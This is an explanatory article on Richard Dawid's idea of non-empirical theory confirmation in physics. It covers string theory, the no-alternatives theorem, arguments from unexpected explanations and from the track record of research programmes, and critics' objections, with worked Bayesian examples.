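# Non-Empirical Theory Confirmation: Arguments from the Track Record of Research Programmes

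## Why physicists trust theories they cannot yet test

Many physicists trust theories that nobody can test yet. Richard Dawid, a physicist turned philosopher at Stockholm University, developed the idea of non-empirical theory confirmation to explain this trust and to argue that it can be reasonable. His reasons come from the research surrounding a theory: physicists have searched at length for rival theories and found none, the theory has provided unexpected explanations, or several similar theories have passed their tests. Critics answer that only tests of a theory's own predictions can count in its favour.

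The argument began with string theory, which replaces point-like particles with tiny strings whose vibrations would account for all the known particles and forces, including gravity. Physicists first tried the idea in 1968 as a description of the strong nuclear force, but it failed. In 1974 Joël Scherk and John Schwarz proposed it again as a theory of everything. More than fifty years later, it has still not been tested. The strings are probably too small for any collider to detect, and the theory is so incomplete that nobody can calculate what it implies at the energies colliders do reach. General relativity was tested much sooner. Quartz's *Philosophers want to know why physicists believe theories they can’t prove* recalls that Einstein proposed it in 1915 and that observers had evidence for one of its key predictions, the bending of light by gravity, by 1919.

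Physicists have waited a long time to test theories before, but Dawid told the interviewer Richard Marshall that most of those theories were particular models within a framework that experiments already supported. String theory, he said, is itself the framework, and it is untested. He compares it to the atomism of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, another fundamental theory that was strongly trusted before it was tested.

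Dawid's *Underdetermination and Theory Succession from the Perspective of String Theory* describes string theorists as treating an unconfirmed speculation as a well-established theory. It adds that their reasons are "common lore", hard to pin to any one text. The evidence for this trust is therefore largely an insider's testimony, though few people on either side dispute it. According to Dawid's *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence*, confidence ran high in the 1990s, physicists from rival programmes pushed back in the early 2000s, and string theorists today tend to defend the theory in public as worth working on, without saying much about whether it is right.

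Trust in string theory is weaker outside the field. Afshordi, Halper and colleagues (2026), in *Big Mysteries Survey*, polled 1,675 readers of the American Physical Society's *Physics Magazine* and members of the society. Asked for the best candidate for a quantum theory of gravity, 18.9% chose string theory, more than any other theory, but 28.7% had no opinion and 17.7% thought that gravity is not quantum at all. The respondents volunteered, so the figures cannot be generalized to all physicists. The smaller *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (2025), which Chen, Halper and Afshordi ran at a 2024 conference, had similar results, with 21% choosing string theory and 51% choosing "other" or "no opinion". Physicists can name a favourite candidate without believing in it, so the share who trust string theory may be smaller still.

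The physicist Lee Smolin attributes string theorists' confidence to groupthink, and Crease (2014), in *Moving the goalposts*, reports that many critics call the theory an "unscientific sham". Critics and string theorists agree that no experiment bears directly on strings, but they disagree about whether anything else can be evidence. Looking first at how an ordinary, successful test works helps show what is at stake in this disagreement.

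### What a successful test does

Most philosophers of science now discuss evidence in the terms of Bayesian confirmation theory, which treats degrees of belief as probabilities. Evidence confirms a theory when it raises the theory's probability, by however little. For a theory T that definitely predicts an outcome E, Bayes' theorem gives the new probability as

P(T|E) = P(T) / (P(T) + P(not-T) × P(E|not-T))

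Here P(T) is the theory's probability before the test, P(T|E) is its probability after the test yields E, and P(E|not-T) is the probability that the test would yield E if T were false.

Suppose five theories fit everything physicists have measured about some particle, one of the five must be right, and a physicist gives each a 20% chance. Theory T and one of its rivals predict that the particle will sometimes decay into two photons, and the other three predict that it never will. Experimenters then see the decay (E). Only one of T's four rivals predicted it, so P(E|not-T) is 1/4, and the probability of T rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25), which is 50%.

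T rose from 20% to 50% because the experiment ruled out three of its four rivals. Those three had held 60% of the probability between them, which was split equally between T and the remaining rival. If all four rivals had also predicted the decay, P(E|not-T) would have been 1 and T would have stayed at 20%. In *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, Dawid (2017) states more generally that a successful prediction confirms a theory because it sets to zero the probability of every alternative that conflicts with the result, including alternatives nobody has thought of.

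The word "confirm" causes confusion here because physicists often use it to mean establishing a theory beyond reasonable doubt, while Bayesians use it for any increase in a theory's probability, even from 20% to 21%. Critics of Dawid, including the cosmologists George Ellis and Joseph Silk, objected partly that "non-empirical confirmation" sounds like permission to stop testing. Dawid replies that it does not mean this, and that no science has ever had a case of conclusive non-empirical confirmation.

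### The rivals nobody has thought of

The sum above was easy to calculate because the example contained exactly five theories. In practice, nobody has a complete list, so a careful physicist would reserve some probability for theories that no one has written down yet. Nobody knows what those theories predict, including how likely they make the decay, so P(E|not-T) is partly a guess.

Philosophers speak of underdetermination when several theories that make different predictions all fit the data available now. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) credits John Stuart Mill with stating the problem clearly in the nineteenth century. Lawrence Sklar, in 1975, and Kyle Stanford, in the 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*, discussed the kind that matters here, "transient" underdetermination, in which future data could separate theories that today's data cannot. Stanford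 is concerned with unconceived alternatives, theories that fit the data as well as the accepted one but that nobody has thought of. He argues that scientists are good at building theories that fit what they know, but much worse at judging how likely it is that some unimagined theory would fit it too.

The history of science gives this worry some force. Whenever one theory has replaced another, the new theory had to account for the data that supported the old one. It was therefore a possible rival even before anyone had thought of it. If physicists keep replacing their theories, today's theories already have rivals that no one has thought of yet.

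Dawid uses the term "scientific underdetermination" for the freedom to choose between a known theory and its rivals, counting only rivals that scientists would accept as serious science and that make some different predictions. This differs from two better-known philosophical problems, neither of which worries working physicists. David Hume pointed out that past observations do not logically guarantee the future, so a billiard ball might, as far as logic goes, pass through the cushion tomorrow. Willard Van Orman Quine considered incompatible theories that no possible evidence could tell apart.

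Much of Dawid's case rests on the claim that anyone who trusts the next prediction of an ordinary, well-tested theory already assumes that the theory has few rivals. Suppose that for every possible result of an upcoming experiment, some respectable theory, perhaps one nobody has thought of yet, fits all earlier data and predicts that result. The past successes of the physicist's own theory would then give no reason to favor its prediction, since each rival would fit the same data just as well. Physicists nevertheless do expect their theory's prediction to hold, and often rightly. In doing so they assume, usually without noticing, that few serious rivals predict a different result.

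The number of rival theories matters only insofar as they disagree about the experiment in question. Dawid's version of the claim is limited in this way because it concerns "local" underdetermination, which covers only theories that a specified class of experiments, such as all collisions up to a certain energy, could tell apart.

The argument shows fairly convincingly that trust in tested theories relies on a hidden assumption about rivals, but it does not show that the assumption is justified. A reader persuaded by Stanford could accept every step and conclude that physicists should trust their tested theories somewhat less, at least when they apply them far from familiar ground. Dawid instead argues that, since physicists' confidence in new predictions so often proves right, there must be some way to estimate how many rivals a theory has. He holds that this estimate has to come from other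 kinds of observation, because the theory's own data cannot supply it.

### Evidence that a theory could not predict

Dawid distinguishes empirical from non-empirical evidence by whether the theory itself could have predicted the observation. He calls the observations a theory could predict its "intended domain". If string theory one day yields a definite number for some measurement and experimenters find that number, the finding is empirical evidence. Physicists have also searched for decades for another way to unify gravity with particle physics and have found nothing as promising. String theory describes strings, so it cannot predict whether physicists will find alternatives to it. If this failed search makes the theory more probable, the confirmation is non-empirical.

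The label "non-empirical" is unfortunate, because a failed search for alternatives is an observed fact about the world, and the search could have succeeded. Dawid told Marshall that trust in string theory should fall if a good alternative turned up, or if other theories that physicists had believed for lack of rivals began to fail their tests.

This requirement of an outside observation excludes many of the reasons physicists give for praising theories. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *String Theory and the Scientific Method* lists the beauty of the mathematics among the usual explanations of string theorists' confidence, but Dawid does not accept beauty as confirmation. Nobody has a measure of elegance that others must accept. Worse, an argument from elegance rests only on the theory itself and the assumption that elegant theories tend to be right. A gut feeling, even a famous physicist's,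 has the same defects. Beauty and gut feeling may guide a scientist's choice of what to work on, but they give nobody else a reason for substantial trust.

*Cosmology and the Slippery Slope from Empirical to Non-Empirical Confirmation* (Dawid 2018) argues that clear cases of empirical and non-empirical confirmation look very different, but that a gradual range of cases connects them. Particle physics has an intermediate example. If one assumes supersymmetry, a proposed symmetry that pairs each known particle with a heavier partner, the strengths of three of the forces meet at a single value when extrapolated to very high energies. The measured strengths do not require supersymmetry, but supersymmetric theories that unify the forces would explain why the three values meet. Dawid's 2006 paper calls this indirect empirical support because the data are real measurements, though none of them is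 a trace of the new particles.

### Why viability and not truth

Dawid considers the probability that a theory is viable, instead of the probability that it is true, as in textbook Bayesianism. A theory is viable in a given range of experiments if its predictions agree with all the data that could be collected there. Newton's mechanics is false, but it is viable for cannonballs and most of the solar system.

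One reason for the change is that physicists' best theories are in a similar position. The standard model of particle physics has passed a great many tests, but it leaves out gravity, so physicists already take it to be an approximation to something deeper. A strict person might give it zero probability of being literally true. By Bayes' theorem, if P(T) = 0 in the formula above, then P(T|E) is also 0, whatever the experimenters find.

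In ordinary testing, philosophers don't have to say how probable a theory is. They can say that the evidence raised its probability and let experimenters' statistical thresholds determine when a result is good enough. Non-empirical evidence, such as a failed search for rival theories, has no agreed thresholds. To claim that such evidence matters, Dawid has to claim that it can raise a theory's absolute probability to a fairly high level, even from a low starting point. Two physicists who agree about every experiment, past and future, may still disagree wildly about whether any theory is true, for purely philosophical reasons. Despite that disagreement, they can both consider whether a theory will agree with the data up to a certain energy.

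Viability also limits which theories the method could defend. A theory that makes no predictions in some range is trivially viable there, so non-empirical evidence cannot add support for it. Dawid's approach therefore does not let physicists "confirm" ideas with no observable consequences. String theory still qualifies, on the assumption that it will yield definite predictions once physicists understand it better.

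Even if the case for string theory were strong, it would support only the theory's success in the next relevant round of experiments, the experiments that could reach the scale of the strings. If a completely different theory replaced it a thousand years from now, string theory would have been false, but the earlier judgement that it was viable at that scale could still have been correct.

### How the debate developed

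Dawid's 2006 paper on underdetermination and string theory, published in *Philosophy of Science*, already contained early forms of the arguments from the lack of rivals, from earlier successes in particle physics and from unexpected explanations. The 2013 book *String Theory and the Scientific Method* developed them at length and brought them to physicists' attention, not all of it favourable. Ellis and Silk objected in *Nature* in 2014, and in December 2015 physicists and philosophers met in Munich for a workshop called "Why Trust a Theory?". Carlo Rovelli, a physicist who works on a rival approach to quantum gravity, argued the opposing case there. His paper *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016) argues that relying too heavily on such evidence makes science less reliable and that string theory is a good example. Dawid later changed the name, and by 2020 new papers, including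 his *Meta-Empirical Confirmation* (2020), used "meta-empirical" in their titles. *Equivalent Gravities and Equivalence Principle* (2025) explains the term by noting that the arguments are not empirical in the usual way but still involve observations. The dispute has since spread beyond string theory. *What Naturalness Measures* (2026) examines whether Dawid's arguments can rescue naturalness, the principle that a good theory should not need finely tuned numbers, and concludes that they support only the part of it that was never in doubt.

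## Dawid's case: few possible rivals make an untested theory credible

Physicists give many reasons for trusting an untested theory, most of them weak. Dawid looks for the strong ones by asking how closely each resembles an ordinary successful test, and he sets three conditions. The reason must start from an observation about the world. A further hypothesis must make this observation likely and, if true, make the theory more likely to be viable. And the theory must make predictions in principle, even if nobody can work them out yet.

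The further hypothesis is necessary because a theory does not predict non-empirical evidence the way it predicts the data in an ordinary test. Such evidence can support the theory only through another claim linked to both.

Beauty and gut feeling fail the first condition, because neither involves an observation beyond the theory itself. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) also argues that appeals to beauty are hard to model as Bayesian updating, and counts them only towards a physicist's prior probability. Somebody could repair the argument from beauty by checking how often theories that physicists called beautiful later passed their tests. The support would then come from the record of tests, and beauty would only decide which theories to count.

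In 2013 the philosopher Dean Rickles suggested a better candidate, a theory's mathematical fertility, meaning its tendency to inspire new mathematics. Whether a theory has done so is a fact about the course of research, so it can serve as an observation. But it is hard to find a hypothesis that would predict fertility and also favour viability. The complexity of the world might explain why theories that describe it are mathematically rich, but a theory of a world more complex than ours could be richer still. Dawid suggests that nineteenth-century mathematicians who studied spaces of many dimensions did fertile work because they went beyond what seemed physically realistic. He allows that somebody may find a suitable hypothesis, but until then he considers the argument's significance doubtful.

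Dawid excludes facts that concern only scientists and their theories, yet he counts a failed search for rival theories as an observation about the world, even though scientists do the searching. The most likely reason is that the result of a search depends partly on how many theories could fit the data, which scientists do not control.

Dawid's further hypothesis is that the theory has few rivals within the reach of some class of experiments. If so, physicists who look for rivals will probably fail to find any. The theory they already have is also more likely to be the viable one, because there are fewer wrong theories they could have settled on. A failed search therefore makes it more probable that rivals are few, which in turn makes the theory more probable.

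Dardashti and Hartmann, in *Assessing Scientific Theories*, compare the link between failed searches for rivals and a theory's credibility with the link between yellow fingers and heart disease. Smoking causes both yellow fingers and heart disease, so one is evidence of the other although neither causes the other. In the same way, a shortage of rivals would explain why searches for them fail and would also make the existing theory more credible.

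### The no-alternatives theorem

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, turned this inference from a failed search into a theorem. Their model has four variables:

- T is the claim that the theory is viable. They say "empirically adequate", meaning consistent with all past and future observations.
- Y is the number of rivals that meet the field's theoretical requirements, fit the existing data and make distinguishable predictions about some set of future experiments.
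- F is the observation that scientists have searched hard for a rival and have not found one.
- D is the difficulty of the problem. It covers everything apart from the number of rivals that affects the search, including the scientists' cleverness and their mathematical and experimental tools.

Counting rivals requires a rule for when two theories are different. Dawid and colleagues treat theories that make exactly the same predictions as one theory, so the Copenhagen and de Broglie-Bohm versions of quantum mechanics count as one. They also ignore differences of detail, such as parameter values. Before 2012, for example, physicists did not know the mass of the Higgs particle or whether there was only one kind, but they were confident about the general mechanism by which the Higgs field gives other particles mass, because they knew of no alternative. Beyond these two rules, they leave it to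 scientists in each field to decide what counts as a separate theory.

The theorem needs five assumptions:

- A1: Once the number of rivals is known, the failed search tells us nothing more about whether the theory is viable.
- A2: The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of rivals.
- A3: For a problem of given difficulty, having more rivals never makes a failed search more likely. For a given number of rivals, greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
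- A4: Having more rivals never makes the theory more likely to be viable.
- A5: There are at least two possible numbers of rivals, both with some probability, such that the smaller number makes the theory strictly more likely to be viable and also makes a failed search strictly more likely at some level of difficulty.

If all five hold, then P(T|F) > P(T), so the failed search confirms the theory. The proof compares the probability that T and F are both true with what it would be if they had nothing to do with each other. Write y(i) for the probability that there are exactly i rivals, t(i) for the probability that the theory is viable if there are i rivals, d(j) for the probability that the problem has difficulty j, and f(i,j) for the probability that the search fails given both. Some algebra then gives

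P(T and F) − P(T) × P(F) = ½ × the sum over all i, k and j of d(j) y(i) y(k) [t(i) − t(k)] [f(i,j) − f(k,j)]

Each term compares a situation with i rivals to one with k rivals. If i is smaller, the first bracket is zero or positive by A4, and so is the second by A3. If i is larger, both brackets are zero or negative. In either case their product is zero or positive, and by A5 at least one term is greater than zero. The sum is therefore positive, so T and F occur together more often than they would if they were independent.

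A2 is the easiest of these assumptions to doubt. Strict requirements on a theory can make rivals both rarer and harder to find, so the number of rivals and the difficulty of finding them may be correlated. The result does not depend on A2, though, because Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, proved a more general theorem without it.

Dawid and colleagues prove that the theorem still holds if the number of rivals may be infinite, as a sceptic might say it is for any set of data. The proof requires that infinity obeys the same ordering as the finite numbers and that the sceptic is not completely certain that the number is infinite. They say that only a "dogmatic" sceptic, who gives infinitely many rivals a probability of exactly 1, can treat a failed search for rivals as irrelevant. In fact, the search is equally irrelevant for anyone who is certain of any particular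 number of rivals, because it can't change their view of how many there are.

They also show that a person can be almost certain that rivals are few while the expected number of rivals is infinite. This happens when the small remaining probability is spread thinly over larger and larger numbers, for instance in proportion to 1/k² for k rivals. Evidence can make the expected number finite if the probability of that evidence falls fast enough as the number of rivals grows, but no evidence can make a finite expected number infinite. Dawid and colleagues take this asymmetry to support the suspicion that evidence usually lowers the expected number. The support is weak, because a finite expected number can still rise a lot, as it normally would when somebody discovers a rival.

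### Does the proof assume its conclusion?

van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the proof begs the question against empiricists, by whom he means people who doubt that anything outside a theory's subject matter can be evidence for it. The number of a theory's rivals is usually outside its subject matter, yet assumptions A4 and A5 make the theory's probability depend on that number.

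Dawid and colleagues argue that the fewer wrong theories fit the data, the better the chance that scientists have found the right one, because scientists have no perfectly reliable way of finding it among them. Van Basshuysen replies that scientists do not pick theories at random. They have developed one theory, hold it because they believe it, and have no idea what its unknown rivals look like. He sees two ways to get from a number of rivals to a probability. One is to appeal to scientists' authority, which is itself non-empirical evidence. The other is to give every possible theory an equal chance, which is hard to justify for theories nobody has seen.

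He is right that the number of rivals does not fix a theory's probability, since one strong rival can matter more than fifty weak ones. But A4 allows rivals to have unequal chances. It requires only that learning that there are more rivals, and nothing else about them, should not make a person more confident in the theory. This is a substantial assumption, but an empiricist would find it hard to reject, because ordinary testing relies on something very similar. In the earlier example of the two-photon decay, a physicist who heard of another theory that was as plausible as T and also predicted the decay would have to lower T's final probability from 50%.

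Van Basshuysen also offers a counterexample to A4, in which a theory becomes less probable when it loses a rival. Ten theories each have a probability of 0.1, and exactly one is right. A background hypothesis follows from theories 1 to 5 and is false if any of theories 6 to 10 is right, so its probability is 0.5. If scientists rule out theory 1, the probability of each remaining theory rises to 1/9, but the probability of the background hypothesis falls to 4/9.

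Van Basshuysen argues that a rational person should then treat the fall of the background hypothesis as further evidence. He updates on it and then on the loss of theory 1, and gets probabilities of about 0.099 for theories 2 to 5 and 0.123 for theories 6 to 10. Theories 2 to 5 would thus have become less probable even though they have one fewer rival.

He mistakenly counts the elimination of theory 1 twice. The background hypothesis became less probable only because theory 1 dropped out, and the figure of 1/9 for each remaining theory already takes this into account. Theories 2 to 5 together have 4/9, which is exactly the new probability of the background hypothesis. His final probabilities should also add up to 1, since exactly one theory must be true, but they add up to about 1.012 because he divides by the old probability that theory 1 is wrong, which his own intermediate step had changed.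 A single correct update raises theory 2 from 0.1 to 0.111, as A4 would lead one to expect.

A4 can fail for a different reason. Dardashti and Hartmann note that the argument assumes there is at least one viable theory to find, and they call this assumption innocuous. It may be less innocuous where the theoretical requirements are themselves in doubt. If physicists insist on a false principle, every theory that meets their requirements will fail, however few there are, and the false principle may even be why so few fit the data. If this happened often enough, a shortage of rivals would count against a theory. The theorem therefore applies best where the requirements on a new theory have good experimental support of their own.

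### How far the probability rises

Dawid and colleagues prove only that the theory's probability rises, not by how much. An example shows what the size of the rise depends on. Suppose a proposed theory has few possible rivals with probability 0.1 and many with probability 0.9. The theory is viable with probability 0.9 if it has few rivals and 0.1 if it has many. When scientists search for rivals, the probability that they find none is 0.9 if there are few and 0.3 if there are many.

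Out of 1,000 such problems, on average 100 have few rivals, and 90 of the theories proposed for these are viable. The other 900 have many rivals, and 90 of the theories proposed for these are also viable. A theory's probability of being viable before the search is therefore 180 out of 1,000, or 0.18.

The search fails for 90 of the problems with few rivals and 270 of those with many, or 360 in total. Of the theories proposed for these 360 problems, 81 + 27 = 108 are viable, so the failed search has raised the theory's probability from 0.18 to 0.30. This is a considerable rise, but the theory is still more likely to fail than to succeed, because problems with many rivals were much more common to begin with.

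Now suppose the problem is so hard that the search would fail with probability 0.85 even if there were many rivals. It then fails for 90 problems with few rivals and 765 with many. About 157 of these 855 problems have a viable theory, so the failed search raises the probability that the theory is viable only from 0.18 to about 0.184. The increase is small because the search would probably have failed whether there were few rivals or many.

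Dawid and colleagues recognize this difficulty. A failed search for rivals is evidence that few exist, but it is also evidence, possibly stronger, that the problem is too hard for present-day science. Suppose a physicist thinks the problem is equally likely to be of the easier kind or the harder kind in the example. After the search fails, the probability that it is the harder kind rises from 0.5 to about 0.70, while the theory's probability rises only from 0.18 to about 0.22.

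The model may even overstate how much a failed search for rivals supports the theory. Dawid and colleagues take it as clear that difficulty has no direct influence on whether the theory is viable. But D includes the scientists' abilities, and scientists who are unable to find rivals may not have been able to find the right theory either. If theories proposed for the harder kind of problem are viable only a tenth as often as the others, a failed search in the half-and-half case raises the theory's probability only from about 0.099 to 0.102. If they were never viable, the failed search would slightly lower the probability. A1 does not hold in either case, so the theorem no longer guarantees a rise.

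The result also depends heavily on a person's starting probabilities. A sceptic who thinks that only one problem in a thousand has few rivals would go from 10.08% to 10.24% in the easier version of the example. Given the theorem, the sceptic has to admit that the failed search is evidence, but can go on ignoring it. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that different scientists will put different numbers into the model, and in a summary for their publisher's blog, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger accept that the support may be substantial or negligible, depending on the context. The philosopher Tushar Menon objects that only implausibly tuned starting probabilities make the support significant. Dawid (2021) replies in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the probabilities the argument needs are plausible in a successful field.

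It is also unclear whether anybody has really searched for rivals. Scientists are rarely paid to look for competitors to the theory they work on, and Dardashti and Hartmann point out that the argument has no force unless the community has tried to explore the space of possible theories. Taking the argument seriously might mean having more physicists develop alternatives. In *No alternative to proliferation* (2017), the physicist Daniele Oriti adds that cautious scientists seldom claim that a theory has no alternatives. They tend to say that it is the best one available or, with some disappointment, the only option left, and neither claim implies that a determined search has failed.

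### Unexpected explanations

Dawid's unexpected-explanation argument starts instead from cases where scientists develop a theory to solve one problem and later find that it also solves others they did not have in mind. String theory, for example, began as a theory of the strong nuclear force, but physicists noticed that one of the string's vibrations had the properties of the graviton, the hypothetical particle that carries gravity.

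Dawid connects such surprises with the number of rivals by comparing the number of possible theories with the number of problems. Suppose a field has ten open problems, each of which some possible theory can solve. If only one theory is possible, it must solve all ten. If two are possible, they solve at least five each on average, so a theory that scientists developed for one problem will probably solve others too. If a thousand are possible, each may solve only one problem, and scientists should not expect a theory to solve more. Unexpected explanations are therefore more likely when few theories are possible, so finding one is evidence that there are few.

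The argument is weaker where many theories are possible, because a thousand theories could each solve several problems if the problems were connected. Dawid concedes that unexpected explanations may result from deeper links between the problems that have nothing to do with the particular theory. Suppose that two puzzling observations have the same hidden cause. Any theory that handled one correctly would then tend to handle the other. The unexpected success would be a reason to believe that the observations are connected, and perhaps to trust whatever the successful theories have in common, but not to favour one of those theories over the rest.

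Modified Newtonian dynamics, or MOND, may be a case of this. Mordehai Milgrom proposed it in 1983 to explain why the outer parts of galaxies rotate faster than their visible matter would allow. MOND changes the laws of motion or gravity at very low accelerations, and it turned out to account for several other regularities in galaxies with the same new constant. Most cosmologists still prefer to explain the rotation with unseen dark matter, partly because MOND does poorly with clusters of galaxies. If they are right, the regularities probably all come from the way galaxies form, and MOND describes them but is not viable as a wider theory.

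Oriti agrees that physicists unanimously regard unexpected explanatory power as a sign of promise. He also observes that Dawid lists several explanations for this power that do not imply the theory is viable. A sign of promise may be enough to persuade a physicist to work on a theory, but Dawid needs unexpected explanatory power to make the theory probable.

### Why neither argument is enough alone

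The argument from the lack of known rivals and the argument from unexpected explanations have different weaknesses, so they are stronger together. If scientists were bad at searching for rivals, that would explain why they have found none, but not why a theory keeps solving problems that nobody designed it to solve. Hidden links between the problems would explain the unexpected solutions, but not the lack of rivals. For Dawid, unexpected explanations are especially important in cases like string theory, which is so difficult that one might doubt whether physicists can judge what the alternatives are. If they can draw unexpected explanations from the theory, they must understand the subject to some degree.

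Suppose in the numerical example that an unexpected explanation, like a failed search, has a probability of 0.9 if rivals are few and 0.3 if rivals are many, and that the two observations are independent once the number of rivals is fixed. Either observation alone raises the theory's probability from 0.18 to 0.30, and both together raise it to 0.50. If the problem is hard, so that the search would fail with a probability of 0.85 even if rivals were many, the two observations together raise it only to about 0.31, and nearly all of the increase comes from the unexpected explanation. If the problems are also linked, so that an unexpected explanation has a probability of 0.85 when rivals are many, the result is about 0.19, and the physicist has learned almost nothing from either observation.

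Whether the theory ends up at 50% or 19% therefore depends on how often searches fail and surprises occur in fields with many possible rivals. A physicist cannot find this out by searching harder or collecting more surprises, because the new results would be open to the same two interpretations. Dawid proposes looking at how earlier theories with the same kind of support fared when experimenters tested them.

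## The meta-inductive argument: support from the success of similar theories

Dawid calls the appeal to earlier theories the meta-inductive argument. Ordinary induction goes from observed cases to a new one, as when someone who has seen many black ravens expects the next one to be black. In the meta-inductive argument, the cases are scientific theories, and the question is whether they passed their tests. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz uses "meta-induction" for something different, a strategy of predicting by following whichever methods have predicted best so far.

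Dawid's argument has four steps:

1. In some field of research, most of the theories that met certain conditions proved viable once experimenters tested them.
2. If those theories had had many possible rivals, scientists would often have settled on a wrong one. The best explanation of their success is that few rivals existed.
3. A new, untested theory in the field meets the same conditions.
4. The new theory therefore probably has few rivals too, and so is probably viable.

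Viability is relative to a range of experiments, so a false theory such as Newton's mechanics can count as a success in step 1. The conclusion in step 4 likewise concerns only viability within a range of experiments, not truth.

Dawid and colleagues compare step 2 to the no-miracles argument, which some philosophers use to defend scientific realism. These philosophers hold that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Critics answer that false theories can succeed too, and that nobody can tell how often this happens without knowing the base rate, the share of all proposed theories that are true.

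An argument from a single success would have the same defect. In the numerical example, only one problem in ten had few possible rival theories, and half of the viable theories came from problems with many. A physicist who learned that one theory had passed its test could therefore give only even odds that it had few rivals. A series of successes is much better evidence, because only 18% of theories in that example are viable, so a long run of successes would be very unlikely.

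### Which theories belong in the record

The strength of the argument depends heavily on the "certain conditions" in steps 1 and 3. Dawid and colleagues left them open, so the earlier theories might share a theoretical approach, an assumption or any other relevant feature with the new one. In *MOND and meta-empirical theory assessment*, De Baerdemaeker and Dawid (2022) are stricter and count only earlier theories that physicists trusted because nobody could find an alternative, or because of that and the theories' unexpected explanations. In *No alternative to proliferation*, Oriti describes the argument in much the same way, as depending on whether such criteria have picked out theories that later passed their tests.

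The evidence concerns a family of theories in the looser version and a way of judging theories in the stricter one. The stricter version suits string theory because a way of judging can apply to a theory that looks nothing like its predecessors. But it requires more historical work, because historians have to establish, for every earlier theory, that physicists had looked for rivals before the tests and found none.

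Dawid told Quartz that whenever particle physicists could find only one solution to a problem, the chances were very high that experiments would eventually verify it. His main example is the standard model. According to Stockholm University's *To trust or not to trust theories in contemporary cosmology*, he believes physicists first understood the model to be the only available solution to a technical problem, and he regards it as a precedent for their confidence in the Higgs hypothesis.

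What else belongs in the record is less clear. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) presumes that the earlier theories include the standard model and general relativity, and finds this awkward. General relativity fits poorly because, as Dawid himself told 3:16 AM, the great frameworks of physics either explained specific known puzzles or faced tests soon after physicists developed them.

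*Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) gives a more direct reason why past successes limit the number of rivals. Any new theory has to agree with what experiments have already established, so each confirmed theory excludes the candidates that conflict with it. The no-alternatives model already allows for this, because it counts only rivals that fit the existing data. The useful information in the record is how many candidates tend to remain after the data have excluded the others.

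### Starting probabilities from past cases

In the earlier calculations, the effect of a failed search depended on what proportion of problems had few rivals to begin with. The theorem does not give that proportion, so Dawid and colleagues propose estimating it from the history of the field.

Insurers do something similar when they set a premium for a new driver. They don't know how carefully the person drives, so they start with the accident rate of similar drivers and adjust it as the driver's own record accumulates. Statisticians call this the empirical Bayes method, in which the starting probabilities come from data about similar cases instead of personal opinion.

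Suppose a new theory resembles several earlier ones in the same research programme, and experiments have confirmed a good share of them. Those tests inform scientists' beliefs about how many rivals each earlier theory had. Dawid and colleagues suggest using these beliefs as the starting beliefs about the new theory's rivals. Two scientists who know the same history would then start with roughly the same beliefs. They acknowledge that this account "remains informal" and only partly justifies relying on a failed search for rivals in practice.

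The numerical example shows what the proposal could achieve. As before, a theory is viable with probability 0.9 if it has few rivals and 0.1 if it has many. Suppose that experimenters have tested five similar theories and that four proved viable. If the new theory has the same chance of success as they did, 0.8, then the share s of problems with few rivals must satisfy

0.9 × s + 0.1 × (1 − s) = 0.8

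This gives s = 0.875. The new theory starts at 0.80, whereas without the record it started at 0.18.

Suppose physicists then search for rivals to the new theory and find none. Out of 10,000 problems in such a field, 8,750 have few rival theories, and physicists find none for 7,875 of these. The other 1,250 have many rival theories, and physicists find none for 375. The proposed theory is viable for 7,125 of the 8,250 problems where the search finds no rivals, so the failed search raises the new theory's probability of being viable from 0.80 to about 0.86.

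Setting s so that the sum comes out at 0.8 is only one way to fill in what Dawid and colleagues left open. Taken literally, their suggestion is instead to use what scientists now believe about the rivals of each earlier theory, which depends on what the scientists assumed before the tests. A physicist who had assumed that one problem in ten has few rival theories would now give each of the four successful theories a 50% chance of having had few rivals, and the failed theory a chance of about 1%. The average is 0.40, so the new theory starts at 0.42 instead of 0.80.

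The physicist could put the 0.40 back in as the assumption about the five earlier theories and average again. This gives 0.70, and further rounds give 0.80 and then 0.84, converging on 0.875. So the two methods agree only if the physicist completely abandons the original assumption in favour of the record, and five theories are a small sample for that.

### Counting the failed search once

Combining the track record with the failed search for rivals can count the search twice. Suppose the five earlier theories also had no known rivals before their tests. The 80% success rate then already describes theories for which searches had found no rivals, and the new theory belongs in that group because its own search found none. Its probability is therefore 0.80, and the failed search is not a reason to raise it to 0.86.

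In that case the success rate already reflects the failed search for rivals. With the example's numbers, an 80% success rate among theories without known rivals corresponds to a 66% success rate among all theories proposed in the field, so the search accounts for the rise from 66% to 80%.

Using the record this way has a large advantage, because it doesn't require an estimate of how often searches fail to find rivals when many exist, the figure that made the earlier calculations so uncertain. Theories without known rivals have succeeded four times out of five, whether that probability is 0.3 or 0.85. The drawback is that the number of rivals no longer enters the calculation. It serves only to explain why the success rate was high, and so why anyone should expect it to continue.

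Scientists might instead succeed because they are good at picking the right theory out of many. Dawid and colleagues mention Bohr's model of the atom, which was fruitful but incorrect, but scientists could be good at choosing without being perfect. If theories with many rivals were also viable 80% of the time, four successes in five would not be evidence about the number of rivals, and a failed search for rivals would leave the new theory's probability of being viable at 0.80.

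For a theory very like its predecessors, it matters little which explanation is correct, since the theory's probability is about 0.80 on either. It matters more for a theory in unfamiliar territory. If physicists chose well in the past because experiments kept correcting them, they may choose badly when experiments stop. They are more likely to keep choosing well if they succeeded because there were very few alternatives and the new problem also has very few.

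### How the three arguments support one another

The track record also has a weakness, since the earlier theories may differ from the new one in a relevant way. De Baerdemaeker and Dawid hold that none of the three arguments gives much support alone, but they are stronger together because each has a different weakness.

The track record of similar theories helps most in interpreting a failed search for rivals. If scientists lacked the ability to find rivals, that would explain why they found none, but not why the theories they accepted for lack of rivals later passed their tests. If physicists had regularly overlooked good rivals, some of the overlooked theories would have been right and the accepted ones wrong.

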